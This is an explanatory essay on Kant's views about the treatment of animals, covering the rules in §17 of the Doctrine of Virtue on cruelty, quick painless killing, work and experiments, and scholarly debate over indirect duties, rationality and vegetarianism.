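# What Kant Allows Humans to Do to Animals: Painless Killing, Work and Experiments

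## What Kant wrote about the treatment of animals

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a Prussian philosopher who founded one of the main traditions in modern ethics, which grounds morality in reason rather than in feeling or the results of action. He held that people have no duties to animals, but that cruelty to animals is wrong because it breaks a duty people have to themselves. He allowed people to kill animals quickly and put them to work, and he condemned some experiments on them. Schopenhauer attacked this position in 1840, but according to Camenzind's *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn* (2021), Kant scholars only began to take a serious interest in it in the mid-1990s.

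Baranzke (2004) points out in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* that Kant published only one text on the ethics of treating animals, §17 of the *Doctrine of Virtue*, which is the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). It takes up less than a page of the standard Academy edition (cited by volume and page as 6:443), and §16, on the page before (6:442), prepares for it. The other main source for his views is his students' lecture notes, which are fuller but carry less authority.

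### The rules in §17

Kant begins the section with crystals and plants. He thinks that someone who destroys beautiful natural things just to destroy them acts against a duty to himself, because the habit weakens the capacity to love something without wanting to use it, and that capacity prepares people for morality. He then says that violent and cruel treatment of animals conflicts "far more intimately" with a person's duty to himself. The particular rules follow, most of them in a single long sentence.

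| Treatment | Kant's condition or description | Kant's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Violent and cruel treatment | None | Contrary to a person's duty to himself |
| Killing | Quick and without torment | Authorized |
| Work | Not beyond the animal's strength | Authorized |
| Agonizing experiments | For mere speculation, when the end could be reached without them | To be abhorred |
| An old horse or dog after long service | Gratitude, as if the animal belonged to the household | Part of a person's duty to himself |

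*Hinweise zur Tugendlehre-Synopse* (Schepelmann and Schönecker, 2018) presents the German wording of the 1797 and 1803 editions side by side. In the German text of §17, Kant first rejects cruelty. He then introduces killing and work with an "although" and places them among the *Befugnisse*, or authorizations, of the human being. He introduces experiments with a "whereas" and mentions them only as something to abhor. Nothing in §17 authorizes an experiment on an animal. Some readers infer a permission from his condemnation of agonizing experiments done for mere speculation. They reason that he would presumably accept some experiments that serve another purpose. This inference is reasonable, and the lecture notes support it, but condemning some experiments does not in itself authorize others.

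(The first edition also contains a slip. Read literally, its main clause makes the duty to *refrain* from cruelty conflict with a person's duty to himself. The 1803 edition corrects the clause, and nobody has doubted what Kant meant.)

Kant uses "authorization" as a technical term. In *Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, the general introduction to the same work, he calls an action permitted when it is not contrary to obligation, and he defines authorization as the freedom that no opposing imperative restricts (6:222). So when he authorizes killing animals, he means only that no duty forbids it. He is not recommending it or giving people a right against the animal. In the same introduction, he finds no legal relation between human beings and creatures with neither rights nor duties, since irrational beings cannot put anyone under obligation (6:241). A way of killing or working an animal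 would therefore fall outside the authorization if it broke a duty that people have to themselves, even if custom allowed it.

### Duties to a being and duties with regard to a being

Kant can limit how people treat animals without holding that people owe animals anything, because he distinguishes whom a duty concerns from whom a person has it to. Breaching a duty *to* a being (*gegen*, in his German) wrongs that being. A duty *with regard to* a being (*in Ansehung*) concerns how people treat it, but they have the duty to someone else. For example, a guest who promises his host to water the plants has a duty to the host with regard to the plants.

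In §16 Kant explains when someone can have a duty to another being. Such a duty is a moral constraint that comes from the other's will, so the other must be a person. People must also be able to meet that being in experience. Animals are not persons, and people cannot meet God or the angels in experience. Kant concludes that a human being has duties only to human beings, because experience shows us no other beings that can have duties or impose them on others.

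In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant divides everything that exists into persons and things. He uses "person" more narrowly than everyday English does, to mean a rational being, able to govern its conduct by a moral law that it recognizes for itself. Each person is an end in itself, meaning its worth does not depend on its use to anyone and others may not treat it merely as a means. Things have only relative worth, that is, worth for persons. Kant took this vocabulary, as Camenzind notes, from Roman law, which had counted slaves and children as things. Broadie and Pybus concluded in *Kant's Treatment of Animals* (1974) that animals are things in Kant's sense, because he thought the only rational nature we know is human. Whether people may therefore use animals as means is a further question, and Kant's answer to it needs a separate argument.

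A thing in this sense can still suffer. Kant describes animals in §16 as the part of nature endowed with sensation and choice, and Baranzke rightly takes this as a rejection of the view, associated with Descartes, that animals are machines. The rules in §17 would make little sense if animals were machines, because it is impossible to be cruel to a machine.

Kant thinks that people regularly mistake duties regarding animals for duties to animals. He calls this mistake an amphiboly, a confusion between concepts that look alike. Müller (2022), in *Kantianism for Animals*, adds that the confusion concerns only the form of the duty, not its content, and that it probably persists after it is pointed out. For example, an owner who feels that she owes her old dog a comfortable last year is right about what to do but, on Kant's view, wrong about whom she owes it to. She may well go on feeling that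 she owes it to the dog even after this is explained to her.

### Two meanings of "indirect duty"

Writers on animal ethics usually say that Kant believed in "indirect duties" to animals. The phrase causes a lot of confusion because Kant mostly used it in a different sense than they do.

The modern usage of "indirect duty" comes from Tom Regan, the American philosopher of animal rights. As Müller explains it, Regan calls a duty indirect if it is owed to someone other than its main beneficiary. Müller's example is a babysitter who has promised a parent to look after a child. The child benefits, but the babysitter owes the duty to the parent and would wrong the parent by leaving. Everything Kant requires regarding animals is indirect in this sense.

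Kant himself generally uses "indirect duty" in a weaker sense, for an action that is not a duty in its own right but happens to be a means of fulfilling one. *When the Tail Wags the Dog* (Timmermann 2005) illustrates this with a debt. If a cheque is the only way to repay it, the debtor has an indirect duty to write one. Only the repayment is morally good, and a debtor carrying cash could have used that instead. Kant's own cases include promoting one's own happiness, which is not a duty in itself but guards against the temptations that misery brings.

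The difference affects how seriously to take the rules. If treating animals decently is an indirect duty only in Regan's sense, it can be a real duty, as binding as the babysitter's, but owed to someone other than the animal. If it is indirect in Kant's sense, treating an animal well is like writing the cheque and has no moral value under that description. Timmermann draws the second conclusion and criticizes other Kant scholars, including Lara Denis and Onora O'Neill, for treating indirect duties as real ones. The wording of §17 does not settle which sense applies. Kant uses "indirectly" and "directly" there as adverbs, writing that gratitude to the old horse belongs indirectly to a person's duty, namely with regard to the horse, but regarded directly is a duty to oneself. Müller reads that sentence in Regan's sense, which seems right because the sentence is about whom the duty is owed to.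 But he also finds Kant's sense in the underlying theory, where compassion is useful as a means to helping other people. Both senses therefore apply to animals, and the reader has to check which one each claim uses. Below, "indirect duty" has Regan's meaning unless otherwise noted.

### Why cruelty breaks a duty to oneself

Kant's reason for the limits is that cruelty to animals dulls the shared feeling (*Mitgefühl*) that a person has at their suffering. He calls this feeling "a natural predisposition that is very serviceable to morality" in dealings with other people, and he holds that each person has a duty to himself not to let such a predisposition wither.

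Shared feeling, or sympathy, is pleasure at another's joy and displeasure at another's pain. Müller observes that it does not require anyone to imagine having the other's experience, so people can feel it for creatures very unlike themselves. He says Kant wants to protect two connections, one between seeing suffering and being moved by it, and one between being moved and being inclined to help. Cruelty most plainly damages the first connection. Someone who still feels sympathy but habitually ignores it damages the second, and on Müller's reading Kant's principle counts against that too.

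In Kant's theory, only acting from duty makes an action morally good; sympathy does not. Later in the *Doctrine of Virtue* (§35), he writes that people have a duty to take an active part in the fate of others, but not a duty simply to share their sufferings. They also have what he calls an indirect duty to cultivate their natural compassion, because this feeling makes it easier to do what duty demands anyway. He recommends, for example, that people not avoid the places where the poor live.

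The last step requires a sufficiently strong duty to oneself. Kant makes one's own moral perfection an end that everyone ought to have. In the introduction to the *Doctrine of Virtue*, translated in *Kant's Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works*, he describes this perfection as doing one's duty because it is one's duty. Müller derives the care of sympathy from this end, since people must keep themselves in good moral condition. Baranzke objects to derivations of this kind because Kant put §17 at the end of his discussion of *perfect* duties to oneself, which are strict, whereas self-improvement is an imperfect duty, which leaves people some latitude about how and how much to do. She is right about the placement, and it counts against reading the rule on cruelty as mild advice about character. But the two readings may be closer than they look. Müller himself separates a negative part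 of the duty (not damaging one's sympathy) from a positive part (seeking occasions to exercise it). §17 states the negative part in its rule on cruelty, and a strict prohibition suits that part, while the positive part looks much more like a duty with latitude.

In §17, Kant treats cruelty to animals as wrong because it violates a person's duty to himself. The common summary, that such cruelty is wrong because it leads to cruelty to people, is inaccurate for this section. Müller stresses that the duty to preserve sympathy holds whether or not a person will ever need sympathy to treat someone well. A castaway who torments the goats on his island and dies there without meeting another human being has harmed no other person, but he has still violated a duty to himself by damaging the sympathy he was bound to preserve.

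Kant's argument still depends partly on a psychological claim. Cruelty, he writes, conflicts with the duty to oneself *because* it dulls shared feeling. Baranzke would prefer to rest the prohibition on the standing of perfect duties and regards the point about dulled feeling as a traditional argument of little weight. On Kant's stated argument, however, the castaway does wrong even if no human ever suffers for it, but his treatment of the goats must at least tend to damage him.

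### The lecture notes

Kant lectured on ethics for many years, and several students' notebooks survive. The one that scholars cite most often on animals bears the name of Georg Ludwig Collins and the date 1784–85. Its discussion of animals is at 27:458–460 in the Academy edition and covers more than §17 does. In it, Kant accepts painful experiments that serve a good purpose.

Kant neither wrote nor approved this set of student notes, and Camenzind reports that Kant was sceptical of such notes in general. They could contain serious errors. For example, one of the notebooks behind Kant's *Lectures on Ethics* (1963), an English translation of a closely related set, has "Argasti" for the painter Hogarth, whose engravings of cruelty Kant mentioned to his class. Camenzind compared the passages on animals in the various notebooks and found that they correspond closely. This is some evidence that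 the passages are accurate, but the notebooks may not all be independent. Lewis White Beck, in his foreword to the translation, thought it possible that the three notebooks behind it are all copies of one lost original.

The notes and the book differ on one point of substance, which is to whom people owe their duties regarding animals. In Collins's notes, Kant says that people have no immediate duties to animals, and that their duties to animals are "indirect duties to humanity" (27:459). In an earlier passage (27:413) the duties are to "other people". In §§16 and 17 of the book, the duty is to oneself. Timmermann suspects a slip by the note-taker and thinks Kant probably said that indirect duties regarding animals are direct duties to the self. Müller likewise counts the passages among the technical errors in the notes. Baranzke gives grounds for thinking that Kant instead changed his mind.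 In the lectures he was following a textbook by Alexander Baumgarten that had a separate heading for duties to animals and spirits, and he moved animals under the duties to oneself only later.

Unlike "other people," the word "humanity" also leaves some room for a duty to oneself, because Kant often uses it for the rational nature in each person, including oneself. Even the second edition of the *Doctrine of Virtue* is not fully consistent. In the 1797 heading above §16, Kant warned against mistaking a duty to oneself for a duty to others, while the 1803 heading refers to duties "to oneself or other human beings" that people mistake for duties to other beings. The body of §16 kept the original claim that the supposed duty to other beings is only a duty to oneself. Where the notes and the published text conflict, then, the published text is more likely to be Kant's considered view. On matters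 that §17 doesn't cover, such as experiments with a good purpose, the notes are good evidence of what he taught and somewhat weaker evidence of what he would have been willing to publish.

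## Why Kant thinks animals may be used at all

Kant authorizes killing and work in §17 without explaining why people may use animals in the first place. His reasons are scattered over works that he published between 1785 and 1798. Put together, they make this argument:

1. Only rational beings are ends in themselves.
2. Animals are not rational.
3. Whatever is not an end in itself has only relative worth, as a means.
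4. So people may use animals, unless a duty to a person (oneself included) forbids it.

### Why only rational beings are ends in themselves

In the *Groundwork* (4:427–429), Kant looks for something that has absolute worth, because he thinks that without it there would be no ground for a categorical imperative, a command that binds every rational being whatever that being wants. He rules out the things people want, because their worth depends on somebody wanting them. A fur coat, for example, would be worth nothing if nobody wanted warmth or status. He rules out inclinations, the wants themselves, because he thinks any rational being would wish to be free of them. Finally, he considers beings that exist by nature and not through our will. He classes those without reason as things, which have only relative worth, so only persons are left.

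Camenzind calls this a regress argument and thinks its real target among natural beings is animals, since they act from inclination alone. Its weak point is that Kant gives reasons for eliminating the objects of our wants and the wants themselves, but none for eliminating animals. Perhaps Kant thought that a creature moved only by inclination could not be worth more than inclinations are. But a creature is not the same thing as its wants. Camenzind borrows Regan's point that an animal's life goes well or badly for the animal, whether or not anybody has a use for it. For example, a hare with a broken leg is badly off even in a forest that nobody visits.

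Kant also gives a positive argument that rational beings are ends in themselves. Each human being, he writes, necessarily thinks of his own existence in this way, and every other rational being does so for the same reason (4:429). Korsgaard (2012), in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, reconstructs the argument from ordinary choices. Suppose a woman saves up for cello lessons because she likes the cello. Her liking it makes the lessons, at most, good for her. Yet she acts as if her having them were simply good, and she expects other people not to get in her way without a serious reason. She treats what matters to her as mattering absolutely, because she takes herself to matter. On Kant's view, only beings who can assess their reasons make choices of this kind. He adds that morality is the condition under which a rational being can be an end in itself, because only a moral being can help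 to make laws for all (4:435).

If this argument works, it shows that rational beings are ends in themselves, but not that only they are. Korsgaard later uses a version of it on behalf of animals.

Müller raises a different doubt, about what the worth of a rational being demands from others. He separates esteem, which acknowledges someone's capacity for moral goodness, from concern, which involves protecting and helping her. Esteem need not lead to concern. A chess player can admire her opponent's reasoning and still try to beat him. If the worth of rational beings calls only for esteem, an animal's lack of that worth would not settle whether it deserves concern. Müller accepts that most readers take the *Groundwork* differently, and Kant does illustrate the worth of persons there with duties not to deceive others and to help them (4:429–430). But Kant still needs to explain why a capacity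 for morality should entitle someone to receive help with problems unrelated to morality, such as a toothache.

### Why Kant does not count animals as rational

Korsgaard describes rationality in Kant's sense as the ability to reflect on the reasons for one's beliefs and actions and to decide whether they are good ones. This is different from intelligence. A crow that works out how to open a latch is intelligent, but it would be rational in this sense only if it could also ask whether it ought to open the latch.

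Kant traces the difference to self-consciousness. The essay *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals* quotes a letter of 1789 to his former student Marcus Herz, in which Kant imagines being an animal. His representations (roughly, whatever passes through his mind) would still follow one another in an orderly way by association and affect his feelings and desires, but he would not be aware of them. In *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), he says that having the "I" in their representations makes human beings persons, different in rank and dignity from things such as irrational animals, "with which one can do as one likes" (7:127).

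Kant offers little evidence that human beings are the only rational beings we meet, and Broadie and Pybus complain that he merely assumes it. *Kantian Ethics and our Duties to Nonhuman Animals* rejects the assumption because humans and other animals evolved from common ancestors under similar pressures, many animals have brains like ours, and they often behave as we do. For example, in well-known experiments on learned helplessness, dogs that had received electric shocks they could not escape did not try to escape later shocks, while other dogs did. Humans show the same pattern. The essay adds that people benefit from believing that animals are not rational, since the belief makes hunting easier.

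Müller thinks no such evidence could show that animals are rational, because the rationality at issue is the freedom to act on a law one gives oneself, independently of the laws of nature, and no observation of nature could reveal that. But no observation could reveal this freedom in another human being either, and Kant still credits human beings with it. If human behaviour counts as a sign of reason, similar behaviour in animals should count for something. Müller's other point is harder to answer. If animals had this freedom, they would be moral agents with duties of their own, and hardly anyone believes that a fox does wrong when it kills a hen. The experiments on dogs suggest that a dog can learn that its efforts make no difference, but judging whether it has a good reason to act requires much more. Most Kantians, including most who want to protect animals, therefore grant Kant that animals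 are not rational and look for the mistake elsewhere.

### The sheep's pelt

Kant expresses the claim that everything else has only relative worth most vividly in "Conjectural Beginning of Human History" (1786), which retells the opening of Genesis as a story about how reason developed. In the last of four steps, the human being tells the sheep that nature gave it its pelt "not for your own use, but for mine" (8:114), then takes the pelt and puts it on. From then on he sees animals as "means and instruments to be used at will" rather than as fellow creatures. At the same moment he realizes that he may not treat other human beings this way. Korsgaard notes that the German word, *Pelz*, can mean either "fleece" or "pelt". She prefers "pelt" because "fleece" softens a harsh point, since a sheep can survive being shorn but not skinned.

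Camenzind objects that sheep did not evolve their skins for the benefit of humans, and that the passage does not deserve scientific discussion on this point. He acknowledges that a Kantian can reply that Kant is describing how people ought to regard animals, not how sheep came to have skins. That answers the biological objection, but the passage still only illustrates the belief that animals are means, without arguing for it. Kant writes that the human being "became aware of a prerogative", so he evidently thinks the prerogative already existed, but he does not explain where it came from.

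Read by themselves, the essay and the *Anthropology* would also leave no room for the limits in §17, since someone who could do as he liked with a horse could torment it. *Rationality, Animality, and Human Nature* quotes a translation of the *Anthropology* that refers to things with which one may "deal and dispose at one's discretion". This wording is easier to reconcile with the limits, because people often have discretion within rules that somebody else has an interest in. The most sensible reading is that Kant is talking in both places about what people owe to animals, which is nothing, and leaving aside what they owe to themselves. Owners have similar discretion over their property, and Korsgaard observes that in Kant's legal philosophy animals' status as property corresponds to their moral status as mere means.

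### How one being can bind another

Kant's other argument starts from his claim in §16 that a duty to someone is moral constraint by that being's will (6:442), and it does not depend on worth. When a man borrows money, for example, the lender can hold him to the debt or release him from it, so her will constrains his. This constraint differs from a threat because both of them are subject to the same moral law and, as rational beings, are also its authors. Kant calls the ideal community of such beings the kingdom of ends. Every member makes its laws and is subject to them, so members can obligate one another, which is why Camenzind calls this the argument from reciprocity. A horse can constrain its rider by kicking, but it cannot put him under an obligation, because it takes no part in making or following a moral law.

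It isn't clear that this account works even between humans. Müller points out that Kant never explains what this constraint consists in, and takes up a challenge from the philosopher Michael Thompson. Thompson imagines two peoples on either side of the Alps who have developed identical legal systems by coincidence. If a member of each people signed a contract with the other, it would bind neither, because neither is a legal person under the other's law. Kant's moral agents look rather like these two, since each gives the moral law to himself. Kant could answer that pure practical reason is the same in everyone, so there is only one law. Thompson finds this metaphysical commitment alarming. Kant was probably willing to make it, but readers who aren't can't use his account to explain why humans can have duties to each other and not to horses.

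Müller adds his own objection. If a duty is by definition constraint by a rational will, a duty to an animal is a contradiction in terms. Yet Kant also says that people mistake duties to themselves for duties to animals, and Müller asks how anything could look like a contradiction. He points out that a square seen from an angle can look like a trapezoid but not like a four-sided triangle. This objection seems less damaging than Müller supposes. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compass, without realising that this was impossible. Müller replies to this kind of defence that it makes ordinary moral feeling incoherent, when Kant wanted philosophy to strengthen people's trust in it. That is a problem for Kant, but it does not make his position inconsistent.

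### From "cannot bind us" to "may be used"

Camenzind argues that even if Kant is right that animals cannot bind anyone, nothing follows about what animals are worth or how people may treat them. The reciprocity argument describes a relation between autonomous beings. To justify the use of animals, he says, Kant needs two more arguments, showing that everything other than autonomous beings has only instrumental value for them and that they have a right to treat it as a mere means. Camenzind finds neither argument in Kant's writings. Being the only moral agents might just as well lead people to look after animals or leave them alone.

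He illustrates the gap with an example from Kant's own political philosophy. Kant divided the members of a state into active citizens, who have a say in its laws, and passive citizens, such as women, children and servants, who have none (6:314–315). The laws still protect passive citizens, and their lack of a vote does not imply that active citizens may use them as tools.

Animals can fairly be compared to passive citizens, who also have no vote. The comparison shows that exclusion from lawmaking is not enough, by itself, to make a being available for use. But the comparison is limited, because Kant holds that passive citizens are still persons who keep their freedom and equality as human beings. The reason to protect them by law therefore does not depend on their having a vote. Animals are not persons in his system, so they lack this other ground for protection.

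A defender of Kant can answer that Kant doesn't need to prove a right to use animals, because he claims only an authorization, which requires only that no duty forbid the use. As Broadie and Pybus put it, the moral law must either demand an action, be consistent with it or prohibit it. If nothing prohibits shearing a sheep, then shearing it is permitted. A prohibition is hard to find outside the duties that people have to persons. Kant's account of obligation rules out a duty to the sheep. His test of whether everyone could act on the same principle doesn't supply a prohibition either, since Broadie and Pybus see no contradiction in everyone's treating animals as if they could not suffer.

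This is a good answer to the demand for a right. It also makes the doubtful claims about relative worth unnecessary, because people could use a sheep even if it had some worth of its own, so long as that worth created no duty.

But this answer assumes that people can have duties only to beings whose wills can constrain them, which is the point in dispute. A newborn baby cannot constrain anyone in this way, yet hardly anyone concludes that its parents owe it nothing. Kant agrees, since he counts the baby as a person from birth (6:280), but he relies on the kind of being it is, not on anything its will can do yet. A critic can then ask why the capacity to suffer should not also be enough for a being to be owed duties.

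The answer also assumes that we may use animals unless there is a reason not to. This assumption is more natural for pebbles than for creatures whose lives can go badly. Someone who thought that harming such creatures always needed a reason would object that Kant doesn't give one. His permission to use animals therefore depends much more on his account of duty in §16 than on his remarks about sheep.

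### Things that can suffer

Kant classes animals as things, along with tools and stones, so critics have asked how he can have special rules for them. Broadie and Pybus take him to argue that people who use animals as means will come to use human beings as means. They object that, for Kant, things are what people should use as means. If using one kind of thing corrupts people, using any kind should, and Kant would have to forbid people to use anything at all. That would be absurd, and it would contradict his own principle that whoever wills an end also wills the means to it. They argue that he cannot appeal to a difference between animals and other things, because the only morally relevant difference he recognizes is rationality, which animals lack. They conclude that he has excluded animals from morality and then tried to bring them back in without justification.

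Müller reports that Regan replied in 1976 that Kant objects to cruelty and ingratitude, but never says people must not use animals as means. Nor is using a person as a means always wrong in Kant's ethics. Anyone who buys bread uses the baker as a means, which is wrong only if they use him *merely* as a means. Regan's reply refutes the objection as Broadie and Pybus state it.

Müller considers a stronger version, on which Kant contradicts himself by holding both that no special moral rules apply to things and that some apply to animals, which are things. He answers that Kant never treats animals as things like any other, because they feel pleasure and pain and people can therefore sympathize with them, as they cannot with a hammer. A passage in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), which Camenzind quotes for another purpose, supports this. Kant writes there that respect is only ever for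 persons, but that things can arouse inclination and, if they are animals such as horses and dogs, even love (5:76).

Müller is right, and his answer also shows where Broadie and Pybus went wrong. A feature can matter morally without giving its owner a claim on anyone. A dog's pain matters in this way because people must preserve their capacity to share in the feelings of others. A man who beats his dog in a temper has to harden himself against pain that he can see and hear, which he doesn't have to do if he breaks a hammer instead.

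Broadie and Pybus raise a further objection that these replies don't answer. Kant's argument that cruelty to animals dulls our shared feeling for their suffering depends on human psychology, but he says that duties rest on reason, which is the same in every rational being. A rational being who had never felt anything at the sight of suffering would have no such feeling to protect, so this argument would give it no reason to treat a dog more gently than a hammer.

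## Quick and painless killing

Kant deals with the killing of animals in six German words of §17: *ihre behende (ohne Qual verrichtete) Tötung*, "their quick killing, carried out without torment". Wolf (1998) observes that such killing does not breach the duty to oneself that cruelty breaches. Both of Kant's conditions concern how people kill. He does not say for what purposes they may kill animals, whether the killing must be necessary, or how many animals they may kill.

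### What the two conditions require

*Behende*, meaning nimble or deft, describes the killer's work, while *ohne Qual*, "without torment", describes what the animal goes through. Kant put the second phrase in brackets straight after the first, so he probably meant it as an explanation. Speed and painlessness don't always go together. Fire may kill a mouse in seconds and in agony, while a vet's overdose of anaesthetic may take several minutes and hardly hurt. If *ohne Qual* explains *behende*, Kant would object to the fire but not to the overdose. In 1797, half a century before surgeons began to use ether, he had little reason to separate speed from painlessness, because a fast and skilful hand was almost the only way to spare an animal pain.

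*Qual* (torment) is a stronger word than *Schmerz*, the ordinary German for pain. A hen may feel a moment's pain when a farmer breaks its neck, but nobody would call that torment. The usual English summary, "painless killing", is therefore slightly stricter than what Kant wrote. His wording also fits his rule against treatment that is violent "and at the same time" cruel. Killing is always violent, so he allows it only when it is not also cruel. This condition should cover the whole process and not only the last second, since a pig that dies instantly after an hour of panic has not died without torment in any ordinary sense.

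Kant's silence about the purpose of killing is more surprising, because he considers the purpose of experiments later in the same sentence. Perhaps he had food and leather in mind and thought them too obvious to mention. But people need a good purpose for an authorized act only if some duty requires them to have one.

### Why shared feeling restricts pain but not death

Kant forbids cruelty because it dulls people's shared feeling at the *suffering* of animals. A man who cuts a calf while it screams has to ignore the screams. If he stuns the calf first, it feels nothing when he kills it, and he has no suffering to harden himself against. The calf still loses whatever it would have enjoyed later, but it does not feel that loss, so there is no feeling for him to share.

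In *Kants Moralphilosophie und die Pflichten in Ansehung der Tiere*, Geismann (2016) thinks Kant's reasoning can be taken further. People also feel an aversion to killing, death and destruction in general, and a corresponding respect for life. Geismann holds that these feelings support morality just as sympathy does, so people have a duty to themselves to cultivate them. He concludes that nobody may destroy life without morally defensible reasons.

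Geismann's rule would add the condition that Kant left out. Geismann cites Kant's remark that a tendency to mere destruction, *spiritus destructionis*, is contrary to a person's duty to himself (6:443). But Kant makes that remark about beautiful lifeless things, such as crystals, and when he turns to animals a few lines later, he mentions only sympathy with their suffering. The rule is still a reasonable development of his argument.

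### Why killing a person is different

For Kant, it is murder to give a sleeping hermit a fatal injection, even if the hermit feels nothing, nobody misses him, and the killer is as kind to other people afterwards as before. Kant would allow the killer to give the same injection to a sleeping sheep of his own. Both victims lose the rest of their lives without suffering, so neither suffering nor the loss of future life can explain why Kant judges the two killings differently.

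The difference is that the hermit is a person. Geismann writes that torturing human beings is forbidden because they are persons, not because they are sensitive to pain. Torture interferes with their freedom, and for the same reason we may not force benefits on people against their will. His explanation also applies to painless killing. Someone who kills the hermit for their own ends stops him from pursuing any of the ends he has set for himself. The sheep has wants, but Kant thinks it has no rational will to override.

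Kant makes the same distinction in *The Science of Right*, an English version of the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*. He imagines how a king might defend a right to send his subjects to war. Potatoes and farm animals exist in such numbers only because people produce them, so people may use, destroy and consume them. The king has in a sense produced his subjects, since far fewer of them could live in the country without his government, so he may lead them into battle as if he were taking them hunting. Kant accepts this reasoning for animals, which can be property, but not for human beings, who are ends in themselves and must have a say in whether they go to war (6:345–346).

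Kant condemns suicide (6:422–423) even though the person who dies has agreed to it, so the victim's refusal cannot be the only thing that makes murder wrong. He thinks human beings must respect the rational nature in themselves as well as in others, and may not dispose of it at will. Someone who kills the hermit therefore wrongs him, whatever the killing does to the killer's own character. A man who kills his own sheep wrongs nobody unless he breaches a duty to himself or to other people.

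### Food, inconvenience, hunting and killing for no reason

Kant raises no objection to killing animals for food if the butcher is quick. Chignell (2020), in *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory*, sums up the position: people may use animals merely as means of feeding, clothing and even entertaining themselves, so long as they do not disrespect the owners or become insensitive to human suffering. Someone who could live well on lentils may still eat veal because he likes the taste. Matthew Altman, who defends Kant's position, considers killing for trivial culinary pleasure and concludes that Kant's verdicts do not contradict theories of animal rights. Camenzind disagrees, and on killing he is clearly right, since Regan's theory of animal rights prohibits even painless slaughter.

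A family is moving to a flat that does not allow pets, and they ask a vet to put down their healthy two-year-old dog. Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of animal rights* criticizes people for freely killing animals whenever they are a nuisance, and many readers would feel the same about this family. Still, the killing would meet Kant's two conditions, since it would be quick and painless. In his lectures, Kant condemns a man who shoots a dog that has grown too old to work, but he does so because of the dog's years of service, and the family's dog has given none. If the dog belonged to a neighbour, the family would wrong the neighbour by killing it.

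Geismann's rule might protect the dog, depending on whether avoiding the trouble of finding it a new home is a morally defensible reason for killing it. He gives no test for deciding that. On Kant's own account, we can say at most that people who could kill the dog without any reluctance have probably already lost some of the feeling he wants them to preserve.

**Hunting.** Cholbi's *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals* (2014) lists killing merely for sport among the things Kant opposed, citing the lectures (27:460). In the English translation of the related notes, the sentence comes directly after a remark about experiments on living animals and condemns "any such cruelty for sport". Kant is therefore objecting to cruelty for amusement, not to every killing for amusement. A hunter who shoots a grazing deer through the heart kills it quickly and without torment, which satisfies both conditions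 in §17 even if he hunts only because he enjoys it. A pack of hounds that runs a deer to exhaustion meets neither condition. Hunters also miss, and a deer with a bullet in its gut may take hours to die. Much actual hunting thus fails Kant's conditions, but because of the suffering it causes rather than the hunter's motive. The king's comparison of war to a hunt is some evidence that Kant saw nothing scandalous in hunting as such.

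Kant seems to object to the killing itself when there is no reason for it. He told his students that the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz once took a tiny worm from a tree to observe it, then carefully put it back with its leaf so that he would not harm it. Kant added that Leibniz would have been sorry to destroy such a creature "for no reason", and called this a natural feeling for a humane man. The story doesn't mention pain, and Kant praises Leibniz for sparing the worm even though he could have killed it instantly.

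Praising a feeling does not by itself establish a duty. Camenzind points out that Kant does not respect the worm morally, unlike some later philosophers who think every living thing deserves respect. But if smashing a crystal just to smash it breaches a duty to oneself, killing a beetle just to kill it should too. In the lectures, Kant also says that nobody should destroy what is still usable, because someone else may have a use for it.

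Leibniz did more than either reason requires. Someone who drops the worm in the grass because he can't be bothered to reach up to the branch has no urge to destroy anything. Kant presents Leibniz's care in putting the worm back as an example, but doesn't say that everyone must do the same. The prohibition that follows from §17 applies only to destruction for its own sake, so it doesn't cover killing an animal for almost any other purpose. A boy who shoots sparrows to watch them fall violates it, but a milliner who shoots them for their feathers does not.

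### The butchers and the doctors

Kant's lectures also contain a remark that makes his permission to kill harder to understand. He told his students that butchers and doctors do not sit on juries in England because they are used to seeing death and it has hardened them. Whether or not English courts had such a rule, Kant uses it to support his claim that tender feelings towards animals help people develop humane feelings towards one another. Because he mentions death and not pain, the remark also applies to a butcher who kills every animal with a single blow. That butcher never causes torment, but he still sees death all day, so on this evidence he may lose some of his shared feeling.

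The example of the jury suggests that killing can harden butchers even when it is painless. One could object that suffering hardened butchers and surgeons, since butchers in Kant's time had no reliable means of stunning an animal and surgeons operated on patients who were awake. But jurors in a capital case help to decide whether somebody will hang, and a court might well worry that a man used to death would find that decision too easy. Kant seems to assume that people have a healthy reluctance about death itself, which familiarity wears away. This supports Geismann's view much better than the passage about crystals does.

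Another way to remove the tension is to distinguish occasional killing from killing for a living. A smallholder who slaughters a pig each winter may find it hard every time, but a man who slaughters several hundred a day could not do his job if he found each killing hard. Kant sets no limit on numbers in §17, but on this view the duty to preserve shared feeling would indirectly limit how much killing any one person does. It would not limit how many animals die, since the killing could be divided among more people.

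Doctors complicate this, since medicine also hardens those who practise it and Kant obviously does not think people should give it up. Perhaps a good enough purpose justifies the risk. The butcher would then need one too, and providing meat to people who have plenty of other food is a much weaker purpose than treating the sick. Alternatively, the duty in §17 may forbid only cruel conduct, not everything that blunts a person's feelings. That would suit Baranzke's reading of the rule as a perfect duty, since a strict duty to avoid every hardening experience would rule out surgery. On this second reading, the butcher may continue his trade, though he has reason to watch how it affects him.

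Kant did not repeat the remark in §17. It may have been only a vivid example for students, and he never concluded from it that butchery is wrong. But if he believed it, his claim that quick killing breaches no duty needs a qualification about killing as an occupation.

### Whether Kant should have been a vegetarian

Dan Egonsson's *Kant's vegetarianism* (1997) uses Kant's principles to argue against eating meat. According to Fieldhouse (2004), in *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics*, Egonsson starts from the obvious difficulty that most people who eat meat have no part in raising or slaughtering animals, so they are not cruel to any. Egonsson answers that Kant's concern about *being* cruel plausibly extends to *accepting* cruelty, and that anyone who eats intensively farmed meat implicitly accepts it.

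He then applies two versions of the categorical imperative. Under the first, a person may act only on a principle that he could will everyone to act on. If accepting cruelty makes people insensitive, then in a world where everyone ate such meat, other people would care less about your suffering, and you probably would not want that. Fieldhouse describes this as a contradiction in the will, because the person wills a practice along with a result that he would reject. The principle does not contradict itself, as a principle of making false promises does. The second version requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Regan had claimed that it gives no guidance about vegetarianism. Egonsson replies that anyone who wants to treat humanity as an end must also want people not to become brutal, so both versions count against eating the meat.

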